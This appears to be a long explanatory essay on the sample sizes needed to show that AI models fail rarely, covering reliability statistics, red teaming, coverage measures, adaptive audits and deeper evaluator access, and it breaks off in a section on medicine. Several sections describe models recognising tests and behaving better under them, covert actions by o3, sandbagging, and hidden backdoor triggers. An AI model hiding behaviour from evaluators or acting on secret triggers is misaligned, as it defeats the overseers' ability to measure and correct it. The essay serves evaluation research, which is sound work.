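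The usefulness of the result then depends on whether the people relying on it share the prior. Suppose a developer believes that its new model fails about once in a million conversations, and expresses this with *a* = 1 and *b* = one million. Its 95% limit is about one in 333,000 before any testing and about one in 367,000 after 100,000 clean conversations. An outside evaluator who starts with a uniform prior, under which every rate is equally likely, gets a limit of one in 33,000 from the same conversations. The developer's stronger claim comes almost entirely from its prior. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found that to claim a typical million hours between failures after only 1,000 hours of testing, an engineer essentially had to believe that figure already.

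A track record is the natural way to justify such a prior belief, but it builds up slowly. If all *n* of a company's previous systems were safe, and we knew nothing about its methods beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will be safe at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine safe models in a row give 10/11, or about 91%. The formula assumes that the next model is similar enough to the earlier ones to be grouped with them, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that no one has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. So a prior is most persuasive after a small change to a system whose failure rate people have already measured, and least persuasive for a new model with new abilities, when testers would most like to save data.

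### What testing could not show for aircraft and cars

Engineers faced these limits long before chatbots existed. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in civil airliners to occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the standard is not excessive. But without prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing, so testers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

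In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in a different way. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would need ten billion hours of testing on average to see one failure. That would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

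Fixing faults as they appear does not close such a gap, because common faults show up early and each later repair removes a rarer one. Littlewood and Strigini report data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, a statistical model put the average time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130, the estimate was 1,054 units, less than four times as long, though total testing time had grown nearly 12-fold.

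Redundancy may not remove the need for large samples, because separately written programs can fail together. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, so it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system would fail about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

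The same caution applies to a chatbot with a second model that monitors its answers. If the chatbot produces something dangerous once in 10,000 uses and the monitor misses one dangerous answer in 10,000, the combined rate is one in 100 million only if the monitor is no worse at the cases where the chatbot fails. Checking this directly would take as large a test as before. Butler and Finelli warn that a smaller test can be falsely reassuring. Two versions of a program could fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and still probably get through 100 years of testing without a joint failure.

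Engineers responded partly by requiring less of software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it has performed, so plants also need separate safety mechanisms. In civil aviation, the certification documents of the time set no numerical target for software errors. They relied on good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought provided far less assurance than was needed.

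Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars running day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving before release.

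A decade later, one company has driven roughly the smallest of those distances. Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put its pace at about 50 million miles a quarter. Waymo drove most of these miles after release, while carrying the public. The 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. At the current pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

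There is already ample data on more common harms. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries, and detecting a larger reduction takes fewer miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Where the cars drive still matters, and Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

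Chatbots are easier to test than cars or aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once without waiting for users to have them. Butler and Finelli made an exception on similar grounds for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. By their figures, a system that handles one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, would need about 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second. Running thirty million conversations would be expensive but possible for a developer. An outside evaluator limited to 10,000 queries a day would need more than eight years.

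Computing power can't supply realistic conversations to start from or reliable judgments of the results. Butler and Finelli remark that deciding whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. In a test built on real conversations, both the starting points and the judgments depend on what users typed.

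## The case for searching for failures instead of sampling them

Red teamers write their own test conversations, so they don't need users' records. They may also need far fewer tests. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice half the time when someone words a question in a particular way, and users word it that way once in 500,000 conversations. The failure rate is then one in a million, and a tester would need to sample about 3 million conversations at random for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A tester who thinks of the wording has a 97% chance of seeing it within five tries.

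Searching for failures works only if they cluster in a few kinds of input. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found strong clustering when they gave three fairly small models school maths problems, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. On other problems, single values accounted for 86% and 81% of the other two models' failures. Kim and colleagues scored the most common of several answers to each version, which filters out random slips, so failures in single answers are probably more scattered.

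Searching suits the gravest risks best, because a single failure is enough to show a problem. But someone has to check what a search produces. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that they had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when reviewing the results of an automated search.

### Human and automated red teaming

A human red teamer receives a system to test, instructions about the harms to look for, and a time limit. The tester tries an input, reads the response and uses it to choose the next input. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions from one sentence to more than 500 words. According to *STAR* (2024), testers given little direction tend to look for familiar or easy failures,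 so a large team may find the same few problems repeatedly.

An automated red team replaces the human tester with a language model, which writes an input, and after the system under test responds and a grader scores the response, revises its next attempt. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team turned to automation when it had too many products to test by hand. In the experiments in *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker that could query the system and refine its approach succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on independent attempts, especially when both had many queries.

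Developers can also train the attacker by rewarding it whenever it succeeds, but it may then keep repeating the attacks that work. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker this way in three runs, against a model that was also learning to resist. Against the original version of that model, the attacker's first-attempt success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The variety of its attacks fell to about 62% of the starting level.

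Automated attackers also do poorly against models more capable than themselves. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, and the success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is a problem for anyone testing the most capable model available, because every other model is a less capable attacker.

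### What a fruitless search shows

A search that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate, because a red teamer's inputs don't represent real use and nobody knows what share of the possible inputs they covered. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The adversarial prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

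The number of attempts is misleading too. Kaur, of the security company APIsec, argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the results of the last, has run only one trial. The 3% upper limit that the rule of three gives for *n* = 100 would be meaningless here. For a second trial, someone has to start over without using the first tester's results.

A fruitless search can be strong evidence of safety if it would probably have found a failure in an unsafe model. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. With a fixed set of prompts, testers would need about 4,400 responses without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But if the search also finds a failure in 85% of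 acceptably safe models, finding nothing lowers the odds by only a third.

Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the calculation, because developers almost never report real ones. To measure the first percentage, a tester has to run the same search on a model known to have the dangerous ability, called a positive control. The result can mislead if the tested model recognises the test and hides its ability but the control model did not. A control also shows only that the search can find the kind of failure the control has. Testers can't build a control for a failure that nobody has thought of, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare situations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that failures that arise when several AI agents interact are especially hard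 to produce in a laboratory, but it still rates red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

### How results vary with testers, time and budget

Two runs of the same search can give very different results. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, ran an automated search on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, using two settings and five random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices). The runs flagged from 0 to 16 possible failures. Across the experiments, 70% to 90% of the flags were false alarms. Extending a search from 20 seconds to 150 raised the number of flags only from zero to one. More searching helped much more in the *GPT-Red* experiments, perhaps because the attacker was far more capable.

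The wording of the instructions also matters. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of red-teaming instructions into 45 versions, gave them all to the same attacking model, and launched 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). More specific instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when they named a specific harm, such as making the poison ricin, because the model refused more often.

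Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. This result is weaker because the five sets of instructions differed in more than whether they included examples. The main patterns held when the team repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms of one kind is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

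Testers with different budgets may also mean different things by a success rate. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it once will usually record a failure, while one who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of recording a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare such figures as if they measured the same thing, and then draw conclusions about which system is safer. (Jones and colleagues put the chance of success on repeated tries to better use, as the basis for forecasts.)

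### Measures of coverage

If red teamers could measure coverage, the share of relevant situations or failure types that a test has reached, they could judge how thorough a fruitless search had been. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes coverage as the field's main aim but says that AI red teaming lacks a coherent theory. Red teamers use several measures of coverage, which can rank the same two searches differently.

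The simplest measure counts the types of failure a search finds. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports how many of six threat categories a search triggered. A category counts as found after one failure, however many others it contains, and missing a type of failure that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score.

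Other measures consider how evenly the failures fall across the categories. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses two of them. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two failures picked at random belong to different categories. Normalised Shannon entropy also rewards an even spread, but gives more credit for rare categories. Suppose there are ten categories and each of two searches finds 100 failures:

| Failures found | Categories reached | Gini–Simpson index | Normalised Shannon entropy |
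|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in each of two categories | 2 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 91 in one category, one in each of the other nine | 10 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The first search ranks higher on both indices, although it missed eight categories. The second search is clearly more useful to someone worried about rare failures. Neither index is defined when a search finds nothing, which is when a tester most needs to know the search's coverage.

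Testers can instead measure what they tried. They can list the topics they tested even if they found no failures, but a topic such as malware covers countless possible requests, and a tester may have tried only ten of them.

Prompt diversity is a finer measure. Tava calculated it by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between these lists. But prompts that look very different may test the same weakness, and nearly identical prompts may test different ones. For example, changing 2/7 to another fraction in the juggling problem barely alters the text but removes most of the failures.

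The rate of new discoveries comes closest to estimating what a search has missed. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a biologist's survey of species and borrows a formula that Alan Turing developed while breaking the Enigma code. If *f*₁ is the number of failure types that have turned up exactly once in *n* tests, the chance that the next test finds a new type is about

*f*₁ / *n*

If 10,000 tests have revealed twelve types of failure, three of them only once, the chance that the next test will reveal a new type is about 0.03%. The formula assumes that the next test comes from the same source as the earlier ones, but red teamers change their approach as they learn. A low estimate may also mean either that the model has no new types of failure left to find or that the search can't find them. Bhatt and colleagues found four types of attack after running about 20 copies of their search.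 With 100 copies, they found 54 attacks, all of the same four types. If a search finds no failures, *f*₁ and the estimate are both zero, which is far less cautious than the rule of three.

### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

Testers who need a failure rate can combine searching with sampling. In stratified sampling, they divide the traffic into parts, sample some parts more heavily than others, and weight each part's failure rate by its share of the traffic.

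Suppose a model fails once in a million conversations, and 1% of the traffic, perhaps conversations about drug doses, contains 90% of the failures. The failure rate in that part is 90 times the overall rate, or about one in 11,000. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 33,000 conversations from that part for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 3 million from all traffic. If the tester finds three failures among the 33,000, the model fails in about one in 11,000 of those conversations. Because that part is 1% of the traffic, it accounts for about 0.9 failures per million conversations overall.

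The smaller sample also reduces false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would raise about 3,000 false alarms in the large sample and 33 in the small one, assuming conversations about drug doses are no harder to judge than others.

But a machine first has to find the 1%. To collect 33,000 such conversations, it has to sort about 3.3 million, slightly more than in the uniform sample. People have to read fewer conversations, but the tester still needs a program that can process every user's conversations.

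The tester also misses failures in the other 99% of the traffic. In this example they make up a tenth of all failures, but the tester can't know that without sampling there too. If the tester checks another 33,000 conversations from this larger part and finds no failures, the part's failure rate could still be as high as one in 11,000, about 90 times the model's true overall rate. Showing that this part fails less than once in a million conversations would take about 3 million of them. Stratified sampling greatly reduces the number of conversations needed to find a failure, but hardly reduces the number needed to show that failures are rare everywhere.

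Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases. The tester draws likely failures more often than they occur in real use, then gives them less weight, so that a failure drawn 100 times as often counts as a hundredth of a failure. Kim and colleagues began with random versions of their maths problems, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, drew those more often, and repeated this for ten rounds. For the same precision, they typically needed 2 to 17 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, and 156 times fewer in the best case. When one model's failures on a problem were common and scattered, the method saved almost no runs.

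These savings may be hard to match with chatbots. Kim and colleagues could list every version of a problem, knew how often each would occur, and knew the right answers. Chatbot testers don't have a list of everything users might type.

The method is easier to apply to a single prompt, to estimate how often the model's answers to it are harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples per prompt gave much the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues devote more of their testing to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal signals, which a tester with black-box access can't see.

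Importance sampling goes wrong when it favours some failures and neglects others, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If the method draws one kind of failure a thousand times less often than it occurs in use, most tests will miss it and underestimate the failure rate. When one does appear, it counts as a thousand failures and the estimate jumps. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by making at least 10% of their draws uniform, so that no failure could count as more than ten. This keeps the estimate stable, but a tester still needs many uniform draws to find a rare failure that the method neglects.

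### Audits that adapt and stop early

Testers often decide what to test next, and when to stop, by looking at the results so far. This makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, because someone who checks the result after every case and keeps going will eventually find a statistically significant failure, even in a model that meets the standard. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed tests that remain valid when testers make decisions this way. The tests are meant for the small audits common in practice, which often use only 10 to 50 cases.

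Their method tests two null hypotheses, which are claims that an auditor tries to refute:

- The model's null hypothesis is that every large enough group of inputs meets a performance standard. Refuting it shows that the model has a failing group.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will home in on a failing group within a set budget of cases. Refuting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

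The calculation works like a series of bets. Suppose the standard is 85% accuracy, and the auditor suspects that the model is only 60% accurate on chemistry questions. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If the model is in fact 85% accurate, the average multiplier is

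0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 ≈ 1

so the auditor can't expect to make money. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. That limit covers the whole audit, however long it lasts, so the auditor can choose each question in light of earlier answers, stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly failing the model. If the model really is only 60% accurate, the stake typically gets there after about 16 questions.

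Zhou and colleagues tried the method on science questions with simulated weaknesses. An auditor who already knew the weak group needed 15 to 25 cases, while auditors who had to find it generally needed more, up to a cap of 250. The researchers also audited a real system that extracts details of patients' lives, such as housing, from clinical notes. Its output matched human readers' 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without seeing the category labels.

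Passing a model takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues proved that any valid test that tries to pass a model before the auditor has used the full budget will pass an acceptable model at most 5% of the time. In the experiments, poor auditors also passed many faulty models, and a reader could easily mistake those passes for evidence of safety.

The failing groups in these experiments made up at least 5% of inputs, so the failures were not rare. If the standard is one failure in 100,000, an auditor who bets on a failure rate of 1% could reject a model after a single failure, provided it comes within the first few hundred cases. But passing the model takes about 300,000 clean cases, as many as the rule of three requires, because the stake must reach 20 and each clean case can multiply it by at most 1/0.99999.

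## The case for deeper access to the model instead of more data

The sample sizes given so far are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Recent models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and some behave better when they think they are. Suppose a model secretly cuts corners on one real task in 1,000 but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then one in 100,000. A test of 30,000 tasks has a 74% chance of showing no failures, in which case the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 10,000, a tenth of the actual rate on real tasks. Adding more test cases would only make the estimate of the failure rate in testing more precise.

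*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It asks developers to give outside evaluators a model's raw chain of thought, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. Apollo has a stake in such access because it tests models for the leading developers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also says that independent evaluators lack the time and access they need.

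### Reading and editing a model's reasoning

An evaluator who can read the chain of thought can see when a model writes that it may be in a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Meta's Muse Spark and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote this, according to their developers' reports. A forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

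Testers who can also edit a model's reasoning can measure whether its awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and counted its covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two comparisons start from different rates, so they are best read separately, but in both, covert actions were less common when there was more reasoning about being in a test.

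In the first comparison, a tester who took o3's behaviour at face value would have underestimated its rate of covert actions by nearly half. That error is serious when comparing the honesty of two models, but small beside the uncertainty in tests for rare failures, where a single observed failure gives a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 220 times its lower limit. However, o3's covert actions were common, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same factor for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Testers therefore can't assume that doubling their upper limits would correct for evaluation awareness.

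### Signs of awareness that a model does not voice

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. To look for this in Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the training. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The training rewards a description for how accurately the second copy can rebuild the activation, not directly for whether the description is true.

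Anthropic applied the verbaliser to automated audits, in which another AI model puts Mythos Preview in difficult situations. The researchers dropped transcripts that mentioned testing, then read the activations just before each reply:

| What the researchers found | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| No sign of evaluation awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
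| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Apollo quotes the 6.5% and 0.8% figures as evidence that reading the chain of thought is not enough. But the table also shows that the verbaliser found no clear sign of awareness in about three quarters of the replies where the model mentioned a test, which made up 1.1% of all replies. Perhaps the model noticed the test only while it was writing.

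As a check, Anthropic read the activations behind about 2,700 replies from real coding work inside the company. Seven, or 0.3%, showed signs of awareness. The gap between 0.3% and 6.5% suggests that the verbaliser responds to something real, although Anthropic warns that real conversations with higher stakes might trigger it more often. In June 2026, Anthropic again reported significant awareness, some of it unvoiced, in a later model, Mythos 5.

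Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any point's description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of these the model never said it was aware of being tested. They also flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate in real coding use could be between about 0.5% and 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence that the model recognized a test.

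Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are better evidence. When they strengthened the model's internal representation of being in a test, the verbaliser's readings of test awareness rose, and when they weakened it, the readings fell. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic never increased the readings. But they warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. The verbaliser's descriptions also contain invented details, and are more reliable about a text's theme than about its particulars.

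Testers with access to activations can also try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. Using a technique called steering, Anthropic's researchers measured how activations differed between prompts that described a test and similar prompts that didn't, then subtracted that difference while an early version of Mythos Preview worked. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

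Steering can damage a model as well as change its beliefs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that strong steering could make models perform worse overall, and that the same technique affected a small version of the open model Olmo 3 much more than a larger one. Anthropic guarded against this by keeping the steering weak and, as a control, also steering with irrelevant differences, such as a train arriving versus leaving. Without such a control, a tester could mistake the damage caused by steering for dishonesty.

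Access to a model's internals can sometimes replace information about its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI auditors to investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Auditors with the verbaliser could find the root cause of its behaviour without seeing any training data. But when auditors could search the early training documents that described the flaws, a simple text search worked well and the verbaliser added nothing.

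### Output probabilities in place of repeated samples

Some forms of access reduce the number of samples testers need, even if the model behaves the same in tests as in use. For example, a tester with access to output probabilities sees how likely the model was to pick each possible next word, as well as the word it picked.

Take an AI agent that reviews suspicious payments and ends each review with "approve" or "block", where approving is the failure. On half of the payments the agent never approves. On the other half it approves with probability 0.002, so its overall failure rate is 0.001. A yes-or-no result from one random payment has a variance of

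0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001

The probability of approval is either 0 or 0.002, always 0.001 away from the average, so its variance is

0.001² = 0.000001

To estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of the rate, a tester needs about 100 probabilities, compared with about 100,000 yes-or-no results.

The saving depends on how the failures arise. If *q* is the failure probability on a particular input and *p* is its average over all inputs, then

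*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *q*(1 − *q*) + variance of *q*

The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no result. Reading probabilities removes the first term on the right, which comes from the model's random choice of words, and leaves the second, which comes from differences between inputs. If the agent approves one payment in 1,000 every time it sees it and never approves the rest, every *q* is 0 or 1 and the first term is zero. The tester then needs to try just as many payments to find the unusual one.

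Most failures also take more than one word. The probability of a particular sentence is the product of its words' probabilities, so ten words at 0.5 each have a probability of about one in 1,000. But a model can phrase a dangerous answer in too many ways for testers to add up all the probabilities. If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, so testers have to sample many chains of thought. The measured probability may also be lower than in real use if the model detects that it is being tested.

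### Fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards

A model may do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. These can look the same to testers who see only the model's outputs.

Fine-tuning can help testers tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't show it. For example, a model might answer 30% of a set of expert questions correctly, then 80% after the tester trains it on correct answers to 50 other questions. Fifty answers could hardly have taught it that much, so it probably had the knowledge already. If the tester had used 50,000 answers, the training itself might explain the improvement, so a small training set gives clearer evidence of a hidden ability.

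If refusals are the obstacle, a tester can use a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Apollo adds that safety training may suppress a tendency to deceive or seek power without removing it. According to Apollo, a version with fewer safeguards could reveal that tendency, but not how often the released model will act on it.

### Srivastava's argument about hidden triggers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the worry about unrepresentative tests into a mathematical proof. It concerns models that behave badly only when an input contains a trigger, and makes three main assumptions:

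- The tester sees only outputs, and has no sample of the inputs that the model will meet in use.
- On inputs without a trigger, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one.
- A trigger appears in a test input with probability at most *ε*, and in a real input with probability at least *δ*, which is larger.

Let *L* be the extra harm per triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument compares two possible models:

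1. One model is safe and the other is unsafe only on triggers. In use, their average harm differs by at least *δL*.
2. A test of *m* random inputs has a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ᵐ of containing no trigger.
3. Without a trigger, both models give the same answers, so the tester has no basis for giving them different estimates.
4. A single estimate can't be right for both. Averaged over the two models, it is wrong by at least half the difference between them.

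Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the two models, the tester's expected error is at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

The four steps in fact give a bound twice as large.

Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in a million but in 1% of real ones, and always leads to harm. A test of 100,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. If it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate, but the true rate in real use is 1%, more than 300 times higher. A model with evaluation awareness fits this description if its trigger is the absence of any sign of a test. So does one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car that engineers tested with little snow but a customer drives in a snowy region.

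In the snow example, testing the car in snow would be simpler than looking inside it. If testers could draw inputs from real use, about 300 would give them a 95% chance of including a trigger that appears in 1% of real inputs. The proof assumes that testers have no such inputs, so it supports using realistic data as much as it supports deeper access, unless the model can tell that the real inputs are part of a test.

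Srivastava's proposed solution also needs real inputs. It uses a probe, which checks the model's internals for signs that a trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when a trigger is present and when it is absent, then by Srivastava's formula about 1.5 million real inputs are enough to estimate the average harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, but a tester who could recognise harmful answers directly would need only about 18,000 for the same guarantee. Testers also have to know the probe's accuracy, which is hard to establish for triggers they have never seen.

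Searching for triggers doesn't always help. If they are scattered at random among all possible inputs, each attempt has the same small chance of hitting one, however clever the search. But scattered triggers are as rare in use as in testing, so the guaranteed error shrinks to (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), which is negligible when *ε* is one in a million. To make triggers both common in use and practically impossible to find, Srivastava has to assume that whoever deploys the model adds a secret code to its inputs, as a saboteur could. Srivastava says the proofs concern worst cases and do not imply that typical models have such triggers.

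### Theft, misuse and exposed conversations

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving testers deeper access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence institute RUSI, lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, theft of the methods used to build it, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation ends.

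The closest precedent for evaluators is LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in 2023. Its complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the report's other examples did not involve evaluators, and some did not involve deep access either. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Output probabilities help testers and also make distillation easier, because each query reveals more than the single word the model picked.

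Versions with fewer safeguards create a different danger. A criminal who stole an evaluator's password could use a model that rarely refuses. Criminals could misuse fine-tuning access in a similar way. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, claimed to have built it by fine-tuning an open model on data about malicious software.

Deeper access may also expose the user records it was meant to replace. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations could reveal a user's gender or occupation, and sometimes contained exact quotes from the conversation. Activations from real conversations therefore need the same protection as the text.

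The proposed safeguards mostly let evaluators use a model's internals without taking copies away. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) says evaluators should preferably work on the developer's premises, but that this is hard to arrange. For remote work it suggests isolated computing environments, restricted interfaces, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* proposes secure rooms, or software that analyses the internals but prevents copying. A company that steers its own model in tests could give outsiders a control to do the same, as Apollo recommends, without showing them the activations.

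*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* combines several of these ideas in a "glass-box" design. Secure hardware runs the model, an interface gives evaluators selected measurements but not the weights, and a checkpoint limits what leaves the system. For example, if a model's weights filled one terabyte and the checkpoint released 100 megabytes a day, copying the weights would take about 27 years. The same daily limit would allow 5,000 activations of 20 kilobytes each, or 25 million probe scores of four bytes each. The hardware is ready, but developers still have to build and test the interface. A limit on volume also can't protect a training method short enough to fit on one page, so developers would still depend on confidentiality agreements and on choosing evaluators they trust.

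## How medicine decides how many cases are enough

Long before AI developers did, medical researchers had to balance learning more against exposing fewer people. Each case in their studies is a patient who gives up some privacy and, in a trial, may be harmed. They have developed detailed methods for choosing a sample size, both for models that predict illness and for trials of drugs and vaccines.

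### Precision first, then sample size

A clinical prediction model turns facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, into a probability that something will happen to them. Before doctors rely on such a model, researchers should run an external validation study, in which they apply the finished model to new patients and compare its predictions with what happened. They usually check three things:

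- Calibration is how well the predicted risks match reality. If the model gives 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should have the event.
- Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who have the event from those who don't. The usual measure is the c statistic, the chance that a random patient with the event got a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5.
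- Usefulness is whether decisions improve when doctors use the model. Net benefit counts the patients the model rightly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 10%, a false alarm costs a ninth as much as a correct flag is worth. A model that rightly flags 30 patients in 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 then has a net benefit of 30 − 90/9, or 20 per 1,000.

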